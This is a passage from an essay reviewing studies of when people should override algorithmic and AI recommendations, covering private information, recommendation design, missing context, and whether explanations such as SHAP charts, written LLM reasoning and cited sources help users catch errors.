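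3. Count the errors in the resulting data, and repeat the process many times.
4. Compare these counts with the number of errors the experts really made.

If the experts know nothing beyond the inputs, it shouldn't matter which of two cases with matching inputs got which decision. If their real decisions contain fewer errors than nearly all the versions with decisions randomly swapped within pairs, they must be using other information.

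Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The Glasgow-Blatchford score rates these patients' risk using nine facts, including blood pressure and haemoglobin. It leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely, but a doctor can ask about them. The doctors clearly had information that the score lacked. In 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge between the two patients would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2.

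The doctors were nevertheless less accurate than the score. They admitted 86% of patients, and 55% of their decisions were right. Admitting only patients who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and would have caught 98% of those who needed urgent treatment, died or had to come back, compared with the doctors' 99%. So a person can know relevant facts that the model lacks and still do worse than the model overall. They would do best to start from the score and depart from it only where those facts call for it.

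The test assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome. That may not hold here, because an admitted patient is already in the hospital and available for an urgent procedure, which the study counts as a sign that admission was right. This problem is smaller because a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the procedure. The test is also hard to use when a model has hundreds of inputs, since few cases will match. It shows only that the doctors used information beyond these nine facts. A model with the whole medical record might have some of that information.

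In a follow-up paper, *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) turned the idea into a method for using human judgement selectively. They look for groups of cases that an algorithm can't tell apart but people can. Even where the algorithm was better than people on average, the method could identify in advance some cases in which human judgement improved the algorithm's predictions.

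However, a better prediction doesn't always lead to a better decision, as the weaker news in the loan example shows. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) criticise the 2023 test on these grounds in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*. They prove that the value of consulting a person equals the expected gain from the cases in which the person's information changes the best action. If it never does, the information has no value for the decision, no matter how much it improves the forecast.

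They illustrate this with a chest X-ray model and five radiologists, who judged 500 images for five conditions, giving 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. When a missed condition and a false alarm were equally bad, the radiologists' readings had some decision value in all 25 combinations. When a false alarm was five times as bad, so treatment was best only if the chance of disease was above 83%, the readings had decision value in only 7. Even in the tenth of cases where radiologist and model disagreed most, the reading left the best action unchanged 97% of the time, on average. The radiologists knew just as much as before, but the model's probabilities were rarely close enough to the new threshold for that knowledge to change the best action.

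This calculation assumes well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. In simulations, Shah and colleagues found that a systematic error in the model's probabilities could make about half of the worthless consultations look useful. Their figure is also an upper limit, because real people may not adjust their beliefs correctly.

### When context beats more data

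Some people would go further and prefer a human to an algorithm altogether, because a human can take unusual circumstances into account. In *The Value of Context*, Iakovlev and Liang (2024) examine when this is wise. In their model, an algorithm has a large set of facts about each person, covering the same things for everybody. A human evaluator learns fewer facts but can choose them to suit the person, as a doctor does by asking questions. To favor the human evaluator as much as possible, they assume that the conversation always brings out the facts that most help the person being evaluated.

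The algorithm still tends to be the better choice. If nobody knows beforehand which of the unusual facts matter, or in which direction, the expected benefit of picking them shrinks towards zero as the number of facts grows. For example, if 20 yes-or-no facts describe each person, there are about a million possible combinations. An evaluator who learns two of the facts is left with 262,144 combinations and can only estimate the average over all of them. Averages over groups that large are nearly identical, so it hardly matters which two facts the evaluator learns. More facts give the evaluator more pairs to choose from, but not enough to make up for the shrinking differences between the averages. Under fairly mild conditions, if the human learns 10% of the facts and the algorithm has 90%, a person who wants an accurate evaluation should choose the algorithm when there are at least 14 facts.

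This result depends mostly on the assumption that nobody knows what the unusual facts mean, which is often false. Iakovlev and Liang give the example of a patient who lived near Chernobyl during the 1986 nuclear disaster and knows that this raises the risk of thyroid disease. A broken leg is the same sort of fact. The result also fails when so few facts matter that a person can mention them all in one conversation. It is therefore an argument against overriding a formula on a vague feeling that a case is too unusual, but not against overriding it because of a specific fact with a known effect.

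The model also leaves out information that only a human can obtain, and assumes that both evaluators reason perfectly. More importantly for overrides, it has the human replace the algorithm, whereas a loan officer can keep the algorithm's 4 to 1 and adjust it for one extra fact.

### What to recommend to someone with private information

If users have facts that the system lacks, the most accurate recommendation may not be the most useful one. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) models a system that can recommend either of two actions or make no recommendation. A user who receives a recommendation and is willing to comply takes the recommended action. Otherwise, the user takes their *active decision*, which is what they would do without a recommendation.

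A recommendation changes a decision only when the user would otherwise have done something else and is willing to switch. The designer should therefore choose the recommendations that work best in those cases, even if they are wrong more often overall.

In an online hiring game, McLaughlin and Spiess gave each of 1,083 participants 25 invented applicants to accept or reject. Participants could see the job an applicant wanted, but the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineers were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of those in communications. One algorithm made the most accurate recommendation it could for each type. Another was designed on the assumption that participants would hire the engineers anyway, so its recommendation for each type was the best one for the other applicants.

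The two algorithms differed only on type E. Most type E applicants were good, so the first algorithm recommended hiring them. But that majority was due to the engineers, and most type E applicants who weren't engineers were bad, so the second algorithm recommended rejecting the type. Participants made the right decision 69.5% of the time with no algorithm, 76.2% with the first and 81.6% with the second. An algorithm acting alone could reach only about 76%. Participants also departed from the second algorithm's recommendations more often, in 25.6% of cases against 19.7%, because its design left them to override it where they knew better.

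Two other versions made no recommendation for some types, and participants scored 78.8% and 80.1% with them. A perfectly rational person would have done best with the second of these, but participants did no better with it than with the simpler algorithm that always gave advice. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that its complexity hurt their performance.

This setting was unusually favourable. The participants' information didn't overlap with the algorithm's, and an on-screen reminder said that the algorithm used only personality type, so they had little reason to count the same information twice. Even so, 376 of the 961 people who received recommendations failed at least one question about how their algorithm worked, and the benefits were clearer among those who answered every question correctly.

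The model needs two assumptions. The first is that a recommendation affects the outcome only through the decision. This fails if, for instance, a manager puts less effort into training a new employee because a machine recommended hiring them. The second is that a recommendation never makes people less likely to take the recommended action, which fails if someone does the opposite of what a machine suggests because the machine suggested it.

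Designers seldom know in advance when people will comply. McLaughlin and Spiess show what the safest policy is when designers have records of unaided decisions and know how each choice would have turned out. The system should recommend an action only where people who chose the opposite were wrong so often that reversing their decisions would help. This works if people are at least as willing to switch when they are wrong as when they are right. If they are less willing to switch when they are wrong, following the recommendations could make decisions worse, and the system should make fewer of them.

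### When overriding feels costly

The discussion so far has assumed that the user wants only to make the right decision. In an earlier paper, *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) assume that people feel worse about a mistake if they made it against a recommendation. For example, a doctor may fear a lawsuit, or a judge may fear a scandal after releasing someone whom the algorithm rated as dangerous.

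In the loan example, let *r* be the cost of refusing a good customer and *d* the cost of a default. An officer should lend if the chance of default is below *r*/(*r* + *d*), which is 50% when the costs are equal. Suppose the officer also bears a personal cost *p* if they lend against a recommendation to refuse and the customer defaults. The officer will then override the recommendation only if the chance of default is below *r*/(*r* + *d* + *p*). If *r* and *d* are both 1 and *p* is 2, the threshold is 25%. An officer who uses private facts to estimate a 40% chance of default should lend, but will refuse. The bank loses the benefit of what the officer knew and records the refusal as agreement with the algorithm.

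In some settings, this makes any recommendation worse than none. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest giving the intimidating recommendation less often, or having the system return "don't know" in borderline cases so that people can act on their own information. They prove that with the "don't know" option, there is always a policy that does at least as well as the person alone or the algorithm alone, whichever is better.

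The proof assumes that a mistake carries no extra penalty when the system outputs "don't know", and that people otherwise use probabilities correctly, which Meehl would have doubted. Because the extra penalty can't be negative, the model can explain why people follow advice they should override but not why they reject advice they should follow.

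## Experiments on missing context

Someone who has facts that a system lacks should depart from its recommendations only when those facts matter. To test whether people do this, researchers give participants information that they withhold from an algorithm, then compare the participants' decisions with the right answers. The extra information usually helps, but participants tend to lose much of its benefit by changing good recommendations too much and poor ones too little.

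### Splitting the difference

A simple way to use advice is to average it with one's own estimate. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong suspected that people who do this give the advice the same weight every time, whether or not they know something useful that the algorithm doesn't. They call this *naïve advice weighting*.

In a hypothetical shop, an algorithm forecasts weekly sales of 140 coats, the best possible estimate from past sales. The manager is worse at interpreting past sales and would have guessed 100. One week a school orders 60 extra coats, and the algorithm has no record of it. The table shows what happens if the manager always chooses the number halfway between the two estimates.

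| | Algorithm | Manager alone | Halfway | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal week | 140 | 100 | 120 | 140 |
| Week of the school order | 140 | 160 | 150 | 200 |

The manager changes the algorithm's forecast by 20 coats when there is no reason to change it, but by only 10 in the week of the school order, when the right change is 60. Weighting the two estimates differently wouldn't solve the problem, because the best forecast for that week is higher than both. The manager would do better to keep the algorithm's forecast of 140 and add 60 for the school order.

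In the experiment, participants forecast demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. They followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't, and this raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

Balakrishnan and colleagues then tested two remedies in separate experiments. Showing people which inputs the algorithm used cut their error by 25%, even when its workings stayed hidden. The shop manager, like the loan officer, needs such a list to know whether to add the 60 coats. The second remedy steered people away from averaging, so that they used only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. This cut their error by 34%. By comparison, if a habit adds 20% to 61% to people's errors, removing it completely would reduce those errors by 17% to 38%. Both remedies therefore seem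 to have dealt with a good part of the problem, though the figures come from different experiments.

### What people gained from photographs

In another online experiment, researchers trained a model to predict house prices from each house's street, city, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. They showed 53 participants the same details and another 48 the details plus a photograph, which the model did not have. For each of 15 houses, participants made an estimate, saw the model's prediction and then gave a final answer. The average house in the data cost about $703,000, and the typical errors were large.

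| Average error | Without photograph | With photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| Model alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Person with model | $160,095 | $148,009 |

People who had both the photographs and the model's predictions beat the model by about $15,000, or 9%. Without photographs, the advantage was under $3,000 and could easily have been due to chance.

The photographs reduced people's error by about $51,000 when people worked alone, but by only about $12,000 when they also had the model's predictions. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because a photograph of a large house on an expensive street adds little to a prediction already based on the size and address. The rest may be because people failed to use information in the photographs.

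Participants with photographs gained about $27,900 per house by moving towards their own estimate when it was better than the model's. That was 45% of the most they could have gained this way, compared with 34% for participants without photographs. But those with photographs lost about $12,800 of their gain because other final answers were further off than the model's predictions. To avoid those losses, they needed to know when to keep the model's prediction, and the photographs didn't make that obvious.

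This is still a better result than usual. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles that compared people, algorithms, and people assisted by algorithms. The assisted people did best in only 16.

### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

The participants in these house-price and demand experiments lacked a professional's specialist knowledge of the task. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists through companies that read scans remotely, and asked them to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with AI predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's reason for ordering the scan.

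The AI had no access to the history. It used a 2019 method, was trained on about 250,000 X-rays, and gave a probability for each condition. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the answers with the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists.

The clinical history improved the radiologists' diagnoses. The AI predictions did not improve them on average, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists and they moved their estimates towards the AI's. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was very confident but worsened them when it was uncertain. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, while making confident ones less accurate. For instance, a radiologist who is rightly sure that a lung is clear might be drawn towards an AI estimate of 40% that mostly reflects the AI's uncertainty.

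Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own information. They also double counted evidence by treating the prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

Double counting can make good advice harmful because it leads people to change their judgement when they have learnt nothing new. Giving the advice too little weight can't do this alone, since people still adjust in the right direction. In effect, the radiologists had the same difficulty as the people forecasting demand, adjusting too little when the AI's advice contained new information and too much when it didn't.

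Because of these errors, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases would be best left either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without it. If radiologists combined the information correctly, giving them the AI's predictions would be worthwhile in many more cases. Another solution is to give the AI the patient histories. It lacks them mainly because privacy law and logistics make them hard to obtain for training, and a hospital might be able to overcome those obstacles.

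Teaching radiologists to trust the AI more might not help much. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), a separate study of fact-checking, found that people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, more because they overestimated the precision of their own information than because they lacked confidence in the AI. The best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones along with its predictions. But showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the confident cases.

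### Telling people what the model lacks

Call screeners in child welfare have said in interviews that they were unsure what information their tool used and wanted help understanding it. Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this kind of help in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022), with 664 people recruited through social media and the crowdsourcing site Prolific.

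Participants predicted the prices of 24 houses, using eight facts about each one and a model's prediction. The model used only five of those facts, because the researchers had removed the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the house's materials and finish. This lowered its accuracy from 80.6% to 69.8%. The researchers chose the houses so that the missing facts would raise the prediction for half of them and lower it for the other half, which meant participants couldn't do well by always guessing higher than the model. Participants learnt the real price after each of the first 12 houses, but not after the last 12, which were the test.

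One group received no information about what the model lacked. A second group saw a list of the three missing facts once, at the start, and a third group saw the list at the start and then a reminder with every house. In the test, all three groups beat the model:

- by $17,466 per house with no prompt
- by $15,560 with the initial prompt
- by $20,226 with constant reminders

Neither kind of prompt made people significantly more accurate than no prompt. The initial prompt increased the errors of participants who had spent less time looking at houses online. They knew that something was missing but perhaps not how much to adjust for it. The constant reminders seem to have prevented this increase in errors.

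The reminders did change how people reached their answers. Holstein and colleagues measured how well a formula based on the model's prediction and the three missing facts reproduced participants' predictions. With constant reminders, the formula's squared error fell by about half. The whole change came from the more experienced participants, who tended to rely on their own reading of the house when they weren't reminded. One of them described starting with the model's prediction and adjusting it for bathrooms and materials, an approach similar to the one Balakrishnan and colleagues encouraged.

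Telling people about the model's inputs reduced error by 25% in the demand experiment but had no clear benefit in Holstein's, most likely because Holstein's participants didn't need the help. With only eight facts to look at and 12 real prices to learn from, even those without prompts worked out that bathrooms and materials mattered. One of them went above the model's prediction whenever the rating was higher than 6. A rule like this worked throughout because the same three facts were missing for every house. In the demand experiment, private information was valuable only in some cases, and people had to work out which. Real cases are probably more like that, and often involve far more than eight facts.

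The type of heating was less useful to know. It predicts price quite well by itself, but adding it to the model would have raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, because the other facts already contained most of that information. During the practice round, less experienced participants who had seen a prompt tried to use it anyway, and stopped once they saw from the real prices that it didn't help. Without that feedback, truthfully telling them that the model didn't include the type of heating could have made their predictions worse.

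### Missing context that people only assume

One experienced participant, who had seen the initial list of missing facts, wrote that the model's predictions "did not help my own predictions at all", partly because they lacked information. This participant overreacted but knew which facts were missing, whereas patients who object to medical AI may have no particular fact in mind. Iakovlev and Liang cite Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) for the finding that people resist AI in healthcare in significant part because they think humans are better at taking a person's unique situation into account.

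That general belief is different from knowing that a system has no record of a particular fact, such as a fast that changes the likely cause of a patient's dizziness. The belief may be right about some systems and wrong about others, and it doesn't help people decide which recommendations to reject.

Researchers could separate the two by giving the system the fact in half of the cases and telling participants when it has it. If people object less when the system has the fact, they were responding to missing context, but if they object just as much, they were probably assuming that they knew something extra. The demand experiment is fairly close to this test. People gave the algorithm much the same weight whether or not they had valuable private information, as we would expect if they always assume they know something extra. However, overconfidence in their own forecasts would produce the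 same pattern, and forecasting sales is very different from worrying about one's own health.

### Giving the missing facts to the system

People can type facts into a chatbot, so missing context is easier to supply than it was with older systems. *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot that had all the relevant facts with one that had only some. In the experiment, 215 students in 81 teams acted as an airline's selection committee and chose a pilot from four candidates, each described by ten facts.

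Everyone knew the same 16 facts, which made the best candidate look weak. The researchers split the other 24 into three sets, so a team had to pool them to see who was best. Twenty-five teams had three people and no AI. Another 28 had three people and a chatbot with all 40 facts. The remaining 28 had two people and a chatbot with only the information that a third person would have had. The researchers didn't tell the teams how much information the chatbot had.

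| | No AI | Chatbot with all the facts | Chatbot with some of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that chose the best candidate | 28% | 68% | 29% |
| Teams that accepted the chatbot's advice | n/a | 79% | 41% |
| Average share of the 24 divided facts mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |

Teams were right to be warier of the partly informed chatbot, since it recommended one of the weaker candidates. But rejecting its advice still left three candidates, two of whom were also wrong choices. All eight teams that succeeded with this chatbot included someone who had preferred the best candidate before the discussion. The other teams questioned the chatbot and discussed its facts at length but failed to combine those facts with their own.

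Participants could have told the chatbot what they knew and asked again, but they seldom did. They talked about giving it facts only about a third as often as they talked about asking it how important a fact was. They may not have realised that the chatbot lacked any information, or they may have thought of context as something to use against the advice rather than to improve it.

Supplying all the facts in advance worked much better, but people still didn't always follow the advice when they should have. Nine of the 28 teams with the fully informed chatbot chose the wrong candidate. Of the 22 teams that had it list all its facts, 18 chose correctly, compared with one of the other six. Seeing familiar facts in the list may have reassured people that the chatbot was reliable. But the teams decided whether to ask for the list, so those that did may simply have been more thorough.

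The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. A current model might detect gaps in its information and prompt the team to fill them. That could work better than waiting for people to volunteer what they know, but they would still have to recognise which of their facts were relevant.

### Stakes, experience and facts nobody listed

The participants had little at stake. Holstein and colleagues paid each participant $6, with another $6 for the most accurate tenth, and the students choosing a pilot received €12 each plus €3 if they chose correctly. The radiologists were doing familiar work, but on old cases, so no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Real stakes could make people use their information more carefully, or make them afraid to override if they would be blamed more for a mistake after rejecting a recommendation than after following one.

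Participants also had little time to get to know the systems. In the house-price experiment with prompts, people counted as "experienced" if they had spent a lot of time browsing homes online, and everyone practised on just 12 houses. The radiologists knew a lot about X-rays, but the experiment wasn't designed to show how they would use the AI after working with it for a year. A nurse who has heard the same alarm for years may have learnt when it is usually wrong, or may have stopped listening to it.

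A more serious limitation is that the researchers chose the missing facts and usually put them on the screen, so participants didn't have to notice a fact or realise that it might matter. Hart, the nurse in Nevada, had to notice the dialysis catheter and connect it with the order for fluids. It is hard to test this ability with a prepared list of facts, because whoever wrote the list has already noticed them for the participants.

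Decisive facts are also rare. If one house in a thousand has a hidden defect that destroys most of its value, an experiment with 15 randomly chosen houses has about a 1.5% chance of including one. These experiments therefore mostly test how people use ordinary facts, such as the number of bathrooms. People who use ordinary facts badly can still be right to override a prediction when they find that the foundations have collapsed.

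## Experiments on explanation

The most common reason for overriding AI in the SAS survey was that it had not explained its decision. In experiments, explanations often do make people override less. But unless an explanation makes the answer easy to check, it tends to reduce overrides of wrong recommendations as well as right ones.

Higher accuracy doesn't prove that an explanation helped people find errors. The invented user who handled 1,000 recommendations overrode about 16% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. An explanation reassuring enough to halve both rates could raise the user's accuracy, even though the user would catch half as many errors.

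| How often the system is right | User's accuracy without the explanation | User's accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 86% |
| 50% | 72% | 61% |

In both rows the user now catches only 30% of the system's errors. With the accurate system, the benefit of following more good advice hides that loss. An experiment's result therefore depends partly on how often the researchers let the system be wrong.

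### What each kind of explanation lets people check

| Explanation | What it shows | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted inputs | The words or parts of an image that counted most | Whether the system responded to something relevant |
| Importance chart | How far each input raised or lowered the output | Whether something counted that shouldn't have |
| Examples | Similar cases with known answers | Whether the cases are really alike |
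| Written reasons | An argument in ordinary language | Whether its facts and steps are right |
| Stated confidence | How likely the system is to be right | Which recommendations deserve a closer look |
| Sources | Documents cited for the answer | Whether they support it |

Many importance charts use SHAP, a method from game theory. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI* describes SHAP as treating each input as a player in a cooperative game and averaging its effect over every possible subset of the inputs. Suppose a model gives a typical used car a 50% chance of being worth more than $15,000. Adding a particular car's mileage alone raises this to 70%, adding its age alone raises it to 60%, and adding both raises it to 90%. Mileage contributes 20 points if added first and 30 if added second, so its average is 25. Age contributes 10 or 20, so its average is 15. The two averages add up to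 the full rise of 40 points.

A buyer could learn from this chart that mileage counted more than age. The buyer would still need to know something about car prices to tell whether 90% was a sensible estimate.

### Highlights and importance charts

Some early evidence supported what people say in surveys. *Making Sense of Recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared a recommender system with people at predicting which jokes someone would find funny. The system did better than strangers, friends and family. People were still reluctant to rely on it, partly because they thought human recommendations were easier to understand. Relying on it more would have helped them, since the system was usually the better judge, but the experiment didn't test how people respond to bad advice.

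In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had participants judge the sentiment of reviews and answer logic questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. They were no more useful than showing the AI's confidence.

Explanations can also fail to expose a badly flawed system. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked for the cause. Some clinicians saw predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. On their own, these predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When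 the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could easily have been due to chance.

A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, cited in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), found that explanations based on features or rules often add nothing to people's performance beyond the AI's prediction alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments on people working with AI and also found no significant benefit from explanations. However, an average effect near zero could hide a gain when the system is right and a loss when it is wrong.

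Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues looked for such opposing effects in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (*Decision Support Systems*, 2026). In March 2025 they recruited 200 people online to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. All the participants saw an AI's recommendations, and 102 also saw SHAP charts. The model was originally right 98% of the time, but the researchers altered some of its input data so that half of its recommendations were wrong. On average, participants switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in about one of the 12 cases, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one in 0.6 cases, so the advice made their judgments slightly less accurate.

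Participants then rated how transparent and competent the AI was, and how responsible it was for the results. Those who rated it more transparent also tended to rate it more competent and more responsible, and participants who gave it a higher rating on either of these were more likely to have abandoned right answers. After adjusting for these two ratings, Matschak and colleagues found that participants who thought the AI was more transparent abandoned fewer right answers. They conclude that transparency encourages people to scrutinize the AI but also to leave the decision to it.

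But the charts had little effect on decisions. Seeing them correlated only weakly with the number of right answers people abandoned (0.11) and the number of wrong answers they corrected (0.04). In a sample of 200, a correlation below about 0.14 can easily arise by chance. Participants also rated the AI after the task, so those who had followed it may have rated it highly to make sense of their behaviour. The experiment is therefore good evidence that trust and over-reliance are correlated, but weak evidence that the charts caused either. Explanations based on features also made almost no difference in a smaller pilot study, *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), where people followed 62.0% of wrong recommendations without them and 62.5% with them.

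### Answers that are easy to verify

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps someone make an individual decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the model's answer. Much of the research on explainable AI has instead aimed to describe a model's reasoning accurately, which they consider the wrong goal for this purpose.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. The user has to decide whether to believe an AI's answer that the maze has a way out. Without an explanation, the user must either accept the answer or solve the maze. If the AI marks a path, the user can trace it and see whether it goes through a wall. They compare this to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, colouring a complicated map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match can take a very long time, but checking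 a finished map only requires looking at each border.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested the idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). Across five experiments with 731 people, they found that over-reliance depended on how much effort checking took and how much people gained from it. Suppose a recommendation has a 10% chance of being wrong and a wrong decision costs a dollar. Checking is then worth at most ten cents of effort. If solving a hard maze feels like 50 cents' worth of effort and tracing a marked path feels like five, a sensible person will check only when there is a path to trace. If a mistake cost six dollars, solving the maze would be worthwhile too. They also found that payment affected over-reliance.

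Fok and Weld also list 29 tasks from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five of them, including trivia questions and mazes. In all five, people working with the AI beat both the AI alone and people alone. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, they did not beat both. In the remaining three, which include both of Bansal's, they did so even without explanations. Hindsight may have made this pattern neater, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already available and, as they acknowledge, verifiability is a matter of degree. Beating both the AI alone and people alone is also a demanding test, and an explanation could prevent some bad overrides without helping people pass it.

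An explanation can also let people verify one answer but not its opposite. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but a path that runs into a wall doesn't prove that there is none. For many decisions that people want explained, no explanation could provide proof. A list of the factors behind a defendant's risk score, for example, can't show whether the defendant will reoffend.

Visual inspection is a more favourable case for explanation. In *Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human–AI Collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues had factory workers check electronic products for defects and radiologists look for lesions on chest X-rays. Some saw only the AI's prediction, while others also saw a heat map of the areas that most influenced that prediction. The heat maps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers and 4.7 among the radiologists.

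These results differ from Jabbour's even though the explanations in both studies marked areas of an image. A worker looking at a marked spot on a product can often see whether there is a defect, but a clinician looking at a marked area of lung still has to decide whether it indicates pneumonia or heart failure. Whether people can verify an answer therefore depends on the task and what they know, as well as the type of explanation.

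### Written reasons from language models

A language model can write a plausible argument for almost any answer, so users now get far more explanation than a chart or a highlighted word. To test whether these arguments improve decisions, Marusich and colleagues asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was right about 67% to 76% of the time on these tasks. One group saw only the predictions, and the others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

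People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with no explanation, but no type of explanation made them more accurate. In a follow-up analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive explanations increased reliance less than neutral ones did, perhaps because people found them suspicious, and also slowed decisions down. Participants learnt the right answer after every case, so they had a better chance than most workers to discover that a prediction could be wrong even when the argument for it was good.

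Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, ran a similar comparison on real decisions. They studied the first round of a competition for ideas to improve global health, working with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises. The 228 screeners, 72 of them experts, decided which of 48 entries should advance. Screeners worked alone, with GPT-4's recommendations, or with its recommendations and reasons. On subjective criteria, they followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. On objective criteria, the reasons made no significant difference.

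This fits the argument about verification, because a screener can check a factual criterion against the application but has little except the AI's argument to go on for a matter of taste. The reasons persuaded experts about as much as everyone else. However, screeners who clicked more around the AI's objective grounds for rejecting an entry were more likely to override the AI, especially when they had its reasons, so some people may have used the reasons to look for mistakes. Another possible explanation is that sceptical screeners clicked more.

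The extra compliance did not lead to better choices. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) report in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* that screeners with AI made better decisions than those without it, but that adding reasons brought no further improvement. In the latest version of the research, described by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, only the recommendations without reasons improved decisions. The reasons led screeners to reject more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. Some of these rejections may have been sensible, since an entry the panel favoured would not necessarily have succeeded.

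### How much expertise helps

Expertise seems to protect people more when they can examine the evidence themselves. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI that diagnosed skin conditions from images, with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the research in August 2026. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than its diagnosis alone did. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1% with the explanations and 14.6% without them.

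MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. This may be because a specific claim, such as one about the edge of a mole, gives the reader something to disagree with. Physicians were much harder to mislead, though Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* notes that clinical training did not fully remove the effect. The explanations did not make physicians significantly more accurate than the AI's diagnosis alone did, but physicians' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right.

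The best result for written explanations comes from a study of radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 difficult cases each. One group had no help, one got a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, one got GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, and one got a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications. The radiologists with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

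Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists catch its errors, but their other results only weakly support this. With the reasoning, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time. Without it, they did so between 25.0% and 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the brief accompanying text was correct. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%), which probably explains part of the benefit. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect in cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong, although it still showed a benefit in an analysis of all the cases that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness.

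The ranked list was worse, with radiologists adopting its first suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where that suggestion was wrong. Doctors are trained to consider several possible diagnoses, and a list that resembles their own method may make them think somebody has already done so.

### Sources as explanations

Cited sources should be easier to check than an argument because a reader can open them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied how 46 physicians in dermatology used cited sources. Each physician answered 16 questions, then saw an AI's answer with the guidelines, textbooks or case reports it cited. The physicians judged whether each source supported the AI's answer, whether or not they thought the answer was right, and then gave their own final answer.

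Participants' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When the AI contradicted them, their response depended heavily on how they judged its sources.

| | Found at least one source supportive | Found none supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

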